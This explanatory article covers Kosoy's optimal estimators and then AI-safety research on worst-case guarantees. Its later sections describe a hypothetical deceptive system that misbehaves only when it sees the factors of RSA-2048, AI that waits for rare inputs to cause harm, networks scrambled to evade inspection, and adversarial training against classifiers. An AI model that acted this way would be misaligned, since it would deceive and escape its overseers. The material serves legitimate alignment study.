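Reporting the probability you believe minimizes your expected squared error. Suppose you think the chance of a yes is p, but you report q. Your expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p) and is smallest when q = p. The absolute difference between report and answer lacks this property. With p = 0.24, reporting 0.24 would give an expected penalty of about 0.36, while reporting 0 would give only 0.24.

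Unlike a heuristic algorithm, which must be exactly right on most inputs, an optimal estimator may have a large error on most inputs, as long as no efficient algorithm does noticeably better. Any heuristic that fails on only a negligible fraction of inputs is also an optimal estimator, because its average squared error is negligible. Kosoy notes that the licence plate example does not strictly fit the definition, since a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. It would need a narrower notion of efficiency.

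### When one half is the right answer

One-way functions give a cleaner example. Let g be a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output. Someone draws two random strings x and y of k bits each, then publishes g(x) and y. The question is whether x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1. If x = 1011 and y = 0110, those positions are the second and third. x has one 1 there, so the answer is yes.

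The published strings determine the answer, because only one x gives that value of g(x). But Oded Goldreich and Levin proved that no efficient algorithm can guess it with probability noticeably better than 1/2. Cryptographers use the term "hard-core predicate" for a bit like this, which is easy to compute from the secret input but unpredictable from the published output.

Kosoy proves that the constant 1/2, whose squared error is always 1/4, is an optimal estimator for this problem. Suppose some efficient Q had an average squared error of 1/4 − δ. A guesser that answered yes with probability equal to Q's output would be wrong with probability equal to the average of |Q − f|, which is at most √(1/4 − δ), and this is at most 1/2 − δ. The guesser would then be right with probability at least 1/2 + δ, which contradicts Goldreich and Levin's theorem unless δ is negligible. So 1/2 is the best probability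 that an efficient reasoner can give, even though the public strings determine the answer.

### Errors that no efficient test can predict

An almost equivalent condition is that

E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x, P(x))] ≈ 0

for every efficient test S whose values stay within fixed bounds. Imagine tickets that pay f(x) and cost P(x), and let S be the number that a bettor sells after seeing x and the price, with negative numbers for purchases. The left side is then the bettor's average profit. The condition means that no efficient betting strategy makes a noticeable profit.

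To see why an optimal estimator meets this condition, suppose a test S with values between −1 and 1 had an average profit of c. Subtracting c × S from P would give another efficient estimator, with an average squared error lower by at least 2c² − c² = c². If P is optimal up to a margin of ε, c can be at most √ε. Kosoy calls this an orthogonality condition by analogy with geometry, where the line from a point to the nearest point on a plane is perpendicular to the plane.

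Learning theorists later studied a condition of the same form, called multiaccuracy. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) define a predictor p of an outcome y as multiaccurate for a collection C of functions if |E[c(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ τ for every c in C. For example, if each c picks out a group of loan applicants, the average prediction for each group must be close to the share of that group who repay. Casacuberta and colleagues also note that complexity theorists used an equivalent notion in 2009, so the basic idea is older than Kosoy's paper.

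A multiaccurate predictor can be useless for guessing the outcome, even when some function in C has a correlation of 1/2 with the outcome. If the predictor is also calibrated, rounding its predictions to yes or no gives guesses that correlate with the outcome at least as well as any function in C does. Kosoy's tests can use the estimator's output as well as the input, so they can also detect poor calibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) showed how to build a predictor that is calibrated on many groups at once and has nearly the lowest squared error in a given collection of predictors, whereas an optimal estimator must have nearly the lowest squared error among all efficient algorithms.

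### Which rules of probability survive

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators obey close counterparts of the laws of probability, even though the definition doesn't include those laws. Some of these results require a small amount of "advice", explained below.

Optimal estimators are calibrated. For example, among inputs with estimates between 70 and 80 per cent, the share whose answer is yes also lies in that range, up to an error of about √(ε/α), where α is the fraction of all inputs in the group. If ε is one in a million, the error is about 1 percentage point for a group containing 1 per cent of the inputs, and about 10 points for a group containing 0.01 per cent.

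Optimal estimators also add like probabilities. If no input has the answer yes to both of two questions, the sum of their estimators is optimal for whether either answer is yes, provided the estimators satisfy the orthogonality condition. Dividing the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M gives a conditional probability. This is optimal for L on inputs that satisfy M, but the margin grows as M becomes rarer.

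If M is hard to rule out, the conditional estimates are also stable on average where M is false. MIRI's *New paper*, its announcement of Kosoy's work, explains that one can condition on a falsehood as long as one lacks the computing power to detect it. That might help decision theorists make sense of what would follow if a fixed program gave an output that it does not give.

The product rule holds for questions that are independent in a suitable sense. In the simplest case, two inputs are drawn separately, one efficient program can generate examples of the first input, and another can generate examples of the second with their answers. The product of the two estimates is then an optimal estimate for whether both answers are yes. For two separate hard-core bits, the product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

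To preserve optimal estimators, reductions must meet a stronger condition than Levin's. In the hard-core example, translating the pair (x, y) into (g(x), y) preserves the answer and produces exactly the right distribution. But the answer is easy to compute from x and y, while the best efficient estimate from g(x) and y is 1/2. Using that estimate for the original problem would give 1/2 for a question with an easy answer. Kosoy therefore requires reductions to be pseudo-invertible, meaning that an efficient program, given a translated input, can draw random examples of the original inputs that lead to it. The translation in the example fails this condition because meeting it would require inverting g. Pseudo-invertible reductions do preserve optimal estimators, and several important classes of problems have complete problems under them.

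Any two estimators that satisfy the orthogonality condition for the same problem have a small average squared difference, but they can still differ greatly on rare inputs.

### When an optimal estimator exists

Whether an optimal polynomial-time estimator exists depends partly on advice, a string of extra information that may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. An algorithm with advice can count as fast even if finding this string takes a long time or, in some cases, is impossible for any computer.

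With advice, every distributional problem has an optimal estimator of some kind, even if no algorithm can solve the problem. The construction gives the estimator a time budget K. For each input size and budget, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error after K steps, among programs of at most about log₂ K bits. The estimator runs this program.

A competing algorithm that takes K² steps might do noticeably better, but this cannot happen often. For yes-or-no questions, the average squared error starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0, so as the budget rises from K to K², K⁴, K⁸ and so on, the error can fall by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. The theorem therefore uses a margin that is looser than a negligible one. It may be large at some budgets but must be small at most budgets on this scale. This margin is loose enough that a problem counts as fully solved even if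 its exact solution takes quasi-polynomial time, such as n^(log n).

No advice is needed if an efficient program can generate random inputs together with their answers. Kosoy compares this to an examiner who knows the answers to questions that the candidates cannot solve. The hard-core bit qualifies, since whoever draws x can compute the answer. The estimator then works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of questions with answers. The size of the batch grows only as a power of log K.
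2. List all programs of at most log₂ K bits. There are about 2K of them.
3. Run each program for K steps on every question in the batch, and compute its average squared error.
4. Run the program with the lowest error on the real input.

A small batch is enough because the chance of a misleading score for any one program shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. A batch whose size is a power of log K is therefore large enough to test all 2K programs reliably. The total time is polynomial in K, roughly K² times the batch size.

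Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. Suppose the question for inputs of size k is whether the kth computer program ever halts, and the input is a random string with no bearing on the answer. At each size, either the constant 0 or the constant 1 is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both constants, so its error must be negligible. It would then determine, for all large k, whether the kth program halts, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

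The same argument applies to computable questions whose answer depends only on k. Kosoy infers that a complete problem for NP with samplable inputs is unlikely to have an optimal estimator without advice, even with the looser margin. An efficient program can generate inputs for this problem, but nobody knows how to generate the answers along with them. Kosoy leaves open whether a fixed number of advice bits would be enough and suggests that the answer might further divide Impagliazzo's five worlds.

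### What the guarantee leaves out

The construction without advice is far too slow to use. A 100-bit program is added to the list only when K reaches 2^100, or about 10^30, and running 2K programs for K steps each then takes more than 10^60 steps. Few useful programs are that short. A faster estimator might exist for a particular problem, but proving it optimal means proving that no efficient algorithm can do better, which usually no one knows how to do.

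Every estimate also depends on the distribution. An estimate of 22 per cent is sensible for a number on a passing car, but not if the friend made the number by multiplying two primes. Kosoy proves that, with enough advice, an optimal estimator stays optimal when an efficient procedure changes how much weight each input gets. However, the margin grows if the new weights favour a small part of the old distribution. Restricting to one input in a thousand makes it a thousand times larger. The theorem therefore gives no protection against someone who searches for the worst input.

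The theory also does not determine one correct probability that 7614829 is prime. An estimator remains optimal even if its outputs change on any finite set of inputs. MIRI explains that an estimator assigns probabilities to a whole family of questions at once. The same number can belong to many families, and its probability of being prime can be different in each.

### Comparison with logical induction

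Garrabrant's team, also at MIRI, took a different approach in the same year. A logical inductor gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities day by day while a slow procedure lists theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The prices must prevent any trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited risk from making unlimited profits.

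Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this requirement. Each day it combines a growing list of traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n on day n, whatever the truth is. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and the gains over all days add up to at most $1. If late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

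In both theories, good probabilities are those that efficient bettors cannot exploit. Kosoy's guarantee is an average over a stated distribution of questions, while a logical inductor needs no such distribution. The inductor's guarantee holds in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes, so it gives little assurance about the probability assigned to any one sentence today. The traders' strategies run in polynomial time, but the inductor is much slower, and its inventors call it "ultimately impractical". An optimal estimator must also be efficient, but the general construction without advice is no easier to use than a logical inductor.

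Logical induction covers far more questions. For example, it gives a probability to the statement that there are no odd perfect numbers (numbers equal to the sum of their smaller divisors). Kosoy doubts that such a probability is meaningful, because nobody can say in advance how long a bet on the statement would take to settle, as they can for a bet on whether a given number is prime. Kosoy has even stronger doubts about statements that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Kosoy's guarantee is more informative for a stated family of questions with checkable answers. Only logical induction offers a probability for a single famous conjecture, but it doesn't guarantee when that probability will become reliable.

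### From estimators to robust bandits

Kosoy, now research lead at the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), has since worked on agents that learn and act. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets out Kosoy's programme for basing AI alignment on the mathematics of learning. A central problem is that an agent's environment may not match any of its hypotheses, especially if the environment contains people or programs as complex as the agent. In episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy presents infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed with Appel, as a response to this problem.

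Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, asked when such learning is computationally feasible. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option, sees an outcome and receives a reward. In a robust bandit problem, the true hypothesis specifies only a set of possible outcome distributions for each option, and an adversary may choose any distribution in that set. V* is the best average reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against every adversary. After T rounds, the learner's regret is T × V* minus its expected total reward.

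Kosoy and Pathak studied the case where the reward is a linear function of the option and the outcome, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Their simplest learner keeps a set of possible average outcomes and chooses the option with the best worst case within that set. It repeats that option for n rounds to average out the noise, then enlarges the set if the resulting average falls outside it. Its regret over T rounds is roughly n + T/√n. Setting n = T^(2/3) balances the two terms and gives regret of about T^(2/3).

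A better method runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T, so a hundred times as many rounds brings only about ten times the regret. This bound holds for every hypothesis in the class and every adversary, without assuming a distribution over problems. No learner can improve on the √T growth rate by more than logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no efficient learner can handle every instance of those versions, but one might still handle typical instances.

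## Does safe AI need a worst-case guarantee?

An optimal estimator can be badly wrong on rare inputs, because its guarantee covers only the average. That may be tolerable for bets on licence plates, but in 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued that it isn't for powerful AI systems. Training makes a system perform well on average over its training distribution, the range of inputs it is trained on. The system may still fail on an input that is rare or unlike anything in training, and a powerful system could do irreversible damage before anyone corrected it. Christiano therefore wanted a worst-case guarantee that the system won't fail catastrophically on any input. He thought the difficulty of getting one was among the most likely reasons that AI built with existing methods might be impossible to align.

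A clean test record gives little assurance that a heavily used system will never fail. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, supposes that a system has behaved acceptably n times, that every later use carries the same unknown chance of failure, and that all values of this chance seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability of at least one failure in the next m uses is then m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next million uses is about 50 per cent. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent would take about 99 million clean tests. The calculation also assumes that later inputs resemble the test inputs, and they may not.

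### Malign failures

Christiano asks only that a system have no malign failures, in which it stays competent but uses its intelligence to pursue a goal nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. Like ordinary buggy software, it may act erratically or let an attacker exploit it. These failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but they don't systematically work against what people value, and Christiano doubts that anyone could eliminate them all.

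Shah (2019) explains in *Alignment Newsletter #43* that no system could meet a standard of avoiding every catastrophe. If the environment can do anything computable and only outcomes count, some environment will produce a catastrophe whatever the system does. A workable standard also has to take the system's actions into account, for instance by asking whether anyone could have known they would cause harm.

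The line between benign and malign failures can blur. Suppose a system predicts someone's preferences and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. It will exploit even a small mistake in the prediction, so an ordinary error turns into a malign failure. Christiano hoped that the line would be sharper for corrigible systems, which let people correct them, but called this hope highly speculative.

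### Searching, proving and looking inside

Christiano's proposals assume an overseer who is smarter than the system and can recognise a malign failure when shown one. Shah notes that preventing such failures would then be easy with unlimited computing power, because developers could test the system in every possible environment and train away each catastrophe the overseer identified.

Adversarial training is a practical approximation to a worst-case guarantee. A second program, or a team of people, searches for inputs that make the system fail, and developers train the system on what they find. The search will probably miss some failures. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds. A year of searching, about 3 × 10^7 seconds, would then reach the 24th failure. A million copies of the system in use for a year would reach the 44th, if they ran into failures at the same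 rate. To help the search, Christiano suggests letting the adversary look inside the system or directly alter some of its internal computation. The alterations would have to be limited, because an adversary with full control could make any system fail. Shah thinks that an adversary with enough extra information might find every failure, but sees no way to know that it had.

Verification means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. Such proofs are very hard to find for complicated networks, and nobody can write down exactly what "badly" means. Christiano suggested that developers could make the proofs easier by training the network to be easy to verify and proving only an undemanding property of it. To specify bad behavior, they could use a slow, trusted model of the overseer, since they would need it only during verification. Shah objected that verification might consult this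 slow model far more often than training does. Christiano replied that it need not if the system's task is hard and the property is easy to satisfy, for example so easy that even a network with random weights has it. Shah agreed that there was no clear obstruction.

The remaining route is transparency, or understanding what happens inside the network. Christiano imagines aliens who used human evolution to breed mathematicians. Behavioural tests might show people faithfully solving every problem they are given. But looking inside their heads might reveal that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

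Christiano thinks malign failures should be easier to spot with transparency tools than benign ones, because training makes a network intelligent only in the parts that training exercises, so a malign failure has to use machinery that already runs on training inputs. Shah at first took this to mean that a network can't behave intelligently on unfamiliar inputs, but accepted the narrower claim after Christiano clarified it. Shah still doubts that the tools could be guaranteed to reveal every failure. Christiano also warns that developers who keep training away the failures they understand may be left with ones they don't understand. If the tools revealed even one potential catastrophe, Christiano would treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

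### Describing a failure instead of producing it

Some dangerous inputs are too hard for any adversary to produce. Hubinger describes a deceptive system that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored at the time. The system can check the factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to find them. Another such system might misbehave only when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody knew then whether such a proof existed, so an adversary could not even show that such an input was possible.

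Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without giving an example. These descriptions are called pseudo-inputs, and they must meet two conditions. It must still be easy enough for a system to behave acceptably on all of them, and the adversary must be able to easily find any on which the system behaves unacceptably. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "inputs that would make the system want to kill everyone", on which no system could behave acceptably.

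Hubinger turns this relaxed adversarial training into a penalty equal to the probability that an input in real use fits the description, multiplied by the probability that the system behaves unacceptably if it does. If one input in a million fits and the system would misbehave on half of those, the penalty is one in two million. A strong overseer estimates both probabilities. One commenter worried that training against the overseer's judgement would teach a system to look acceptable. Hubinger replied that the judgement has to be reliable only until a system becomes deceptive, so the aim is to prevent deception from starting.

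Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested ordinary adversarial training on a small scale in 2022. Its researchers used a language model that took three sentences of fan fiction and generated the next one. They defined a "catastrophe" as a sentence that introduced a new injury. They left the generator unchanged, trained a classifier to reject such sentences, and generated new sentences until the classifier accepted one. A classifier that rejected everything would be perfectly safe but useless, so they also had people compare the quality of filtered and unfiltered text. Strict filtering did little harm to quality.

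Contractors then wrote descriptions of injuries that they hoped the classifier would miss, using its numerical score as a guide. The team had GPT-3 paraphrase such examples, gave contractors a rewriting tool, and trained the classifier on the examples it got wrong. After this training, contractors took about twice as long to find a new failure. The time rose from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. Redwood reported that the classifier became more robust to all three kinds of attack, with no effect on its performance on ordinary inputs.

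Daniel Ziegler, who led the work, called the results "a little bit disappointing" on episode 17 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2022). The team had hoped for reliability of something like 99.999 per cent, but adversarial training brought no measurable improvement on ordinary text, and Ziegler expected that other kinds of attack would still work. The lack of improvement on ordinary text matters because a deceptive system could fail on ordinary inputs too. Ziegler pointed out that it could fail at random, so rarely that it would probably not fail during training but would at some point in years of use.

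### Worst case over what?

Christiano's guarantee covers the worst case over the inputs to one system. A method for training or checking systems has a different worst case, over all the networks it might have to handle. Christiano's later research addresses a third, over the ways machine learning might turn out to work. Nobody knows for certain what large networks learn or how they generalise, so Christiano looks for training methods that would prevent severe misalignment whatever the answers are. He proposes an algorithm, tells a story in which it fails, and revises the algorithm, treating each story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't.

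Christiano compares severe misalignment to insecure software, which is common but comes from avoidable mistakes. A critic replied that people can count on bridges staying up only because somebody knows how to design them, and that nobody can yet sketch an AI system that would stay aligned.

Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst. The assumption fits best when something is optimising against you. If ten people check the plans of a misaligned AI that is more capable than they are, it will look for a harmful plan that they would miss. The AI can therefore still be dangerous even if only a small share of possible plans are harmful.

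Shlegeris argues that training is different. It might well produce a misaligned system because most of the systems it could find are misaligned, but the algorithm doesn't search for misaligned ones. If half of those systems were aligned, training would have a 50 per cent chance of producing an aligned one. Cryptographers assume that someone is listening to every message for yet another reason. They know that most messages have no eavesdropper, but a method that works under this assumption also works in easier cases.

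These reasons support different guarantees. A deceptive system may wait for the input on which it can do the most harm, so its developers have reason to consider the worst input. But they need a separate argument for expecting training to produce the worst possible network. A machine-learning researcher whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions told Shlegeris that most such assumptions make alignment impossible. The researcher also expected that Redwood could not defend against even a fairly restricted adversary without losing accuracy, but still thought the project was worth trying.

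### Estimating a tiny probability

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, now treats catastrophic failure as a probability to estimate. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a detector C that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 for any other. If M(x) is the system's output on input x, the chance of catastrophe is the average of C(M(x)) over some distribution of inputs. An adversary adjusts the distribution to raise this average, while developers train the system to lower it. Even with a perfect detector, the developers would need a way to measure the average, and random sampling doesn't work when catastrophes are very rare.

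ARC gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is

10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18.

Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing one catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10^18 samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about 10^6 samples, or 3 × 10^6 in total. This method depends on knowing from the structure of the system that the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of catastrophe would be one in a million.

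An estimate of this kind is mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's weights without assuming that unseen inputs resemble sampled ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs out of 2^n. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/2^n unless it had a structural explanation for why the other inputs should behave the same way.

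ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic estimate is always at least as accurate as random sampling for the same computing time. Let M now stand for the network and detector together, with weights θ, and let its input consist of a context c and a remainder x, both random. The estimator G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε, and an explanation π of the network's structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and it must satisfy

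E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

The right-hand side is the average squared error of a sampler that uses 1/ε² inputs. Both sides average over contexts and inputs, but the inequality must hold for every architecture, every setting of the weights and every tolerance. Without the contexts, π could just contain the answer. In a more practical version, a second program monitors the network's training and writes the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training does. The inequality then also averages over the random choices made during training.

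Matching sampling would not by itself solve the problem of rare catastrophes. An event of small probability p has a variance of about p, so the principle allows a typical error of ε√p. Making that error smaller than p requires 1/ε² to exceed 1/p, which takes as much computing as sampling does. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have so much structure, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

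### Random networks and trained ones

In 2026 ARC beat sampling at estimating the average output of untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and replaces negative results with zero. The weights are random, and the inputs come from a normal distribution. ARC's algorithm estimates the average without running the network, by approximating means, variances, covariances and higher statistics of the same family, called cumulants, layer by layer.

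For networks of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. ARC's algorithm reaches a similar error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, provided that ε shrinks suitably as n grows. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, its best versions beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

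The advantage was larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as N samples require, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 per cent. If N is a million, such an event has a chance of one in 100 million and would almost certainly not appear in the samples.

These results are averages over random weights, so they do not guarantee anything about a particular network. The algorithm also handles depth less well than sampling does, and it often takes longer to run on real hardware because ARC has not optimised it.

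Trained networks pose a harder problem, because ARC's algorithm tracks the simplest departures from bell-shaped approximations, and after training some complicated departures may matter much more. The estimator would need advice about which ones to follow. One idea is to find a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw, which would turn a worst-case network into an average-case one. This can't work exactly as stated, because a network might, for example, begin by computing a one-way function of its own weights.

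Deliberate concealment would be even worse. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts that standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless against a network scrambled in this way. ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. The article admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

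### Do hardness results make alignment impossible?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that safe machine learning is impossible, partly because safety is too hard to verify. Yao's proof takes a logical formula and builds a system that acts dangerously exactly when its input makes the formula false, so the system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for every input. Deciding whether it is true for every input is as hard as deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, so if P ≠ NP, no efficient program can verify safety for every system.

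Perfect safety is a very strict standard, and the theorem barely extends beyond it. Yao allows a system to fail on a fraction ε of inputs, but only if ε is below the smallest non-zero failure rate possible. If inputs have n bits and all count equally, that rate is 2^−n. Yao expects society to demand at most one failure in a billion, which the theorem covers only when n is less than 30. There would then be at most about 540 million inputs, so a tester could try them all. For longer inputs, three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion. Those tests would be expensive and wouldn't show how often the system fails on a different distribution of inputs, but the number needed doesn't grow with n.

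Yao anticipates an objection based on the average case and replies that capable, misaligned systems seek out edge cases, so every deployment becomes a worst case. Shlegeris also thinks worst-case reasoning is right in this situation. But Yao's reply supports considering the worst case over inputs, while the theorem concerns the worst case over systems, including those built to encode difficult formulas. Developers choose which systems to build and can favour ones that are easy to check, though this argument against Yao is weaker if a deceptive system could scramble its own workings.

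*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), a position paper strongly sceptical about alignment, cites Yao's theorem and similar theorems about neural networks. Großmann acknowledges that these are general worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system or every alignment property is hard to verify. Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate for anyone who wants a general guarantee in an open-ended world, and warns that rare failures add up. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails on one in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days.

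Another response is to limit the objectives a system must be aligned with. Nayebi found that aligning AI with too many objectives runs into complexity barriers, even when the alignment only has to be approximate and probable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore proposes a small set of values meant to keep a system open to correction.
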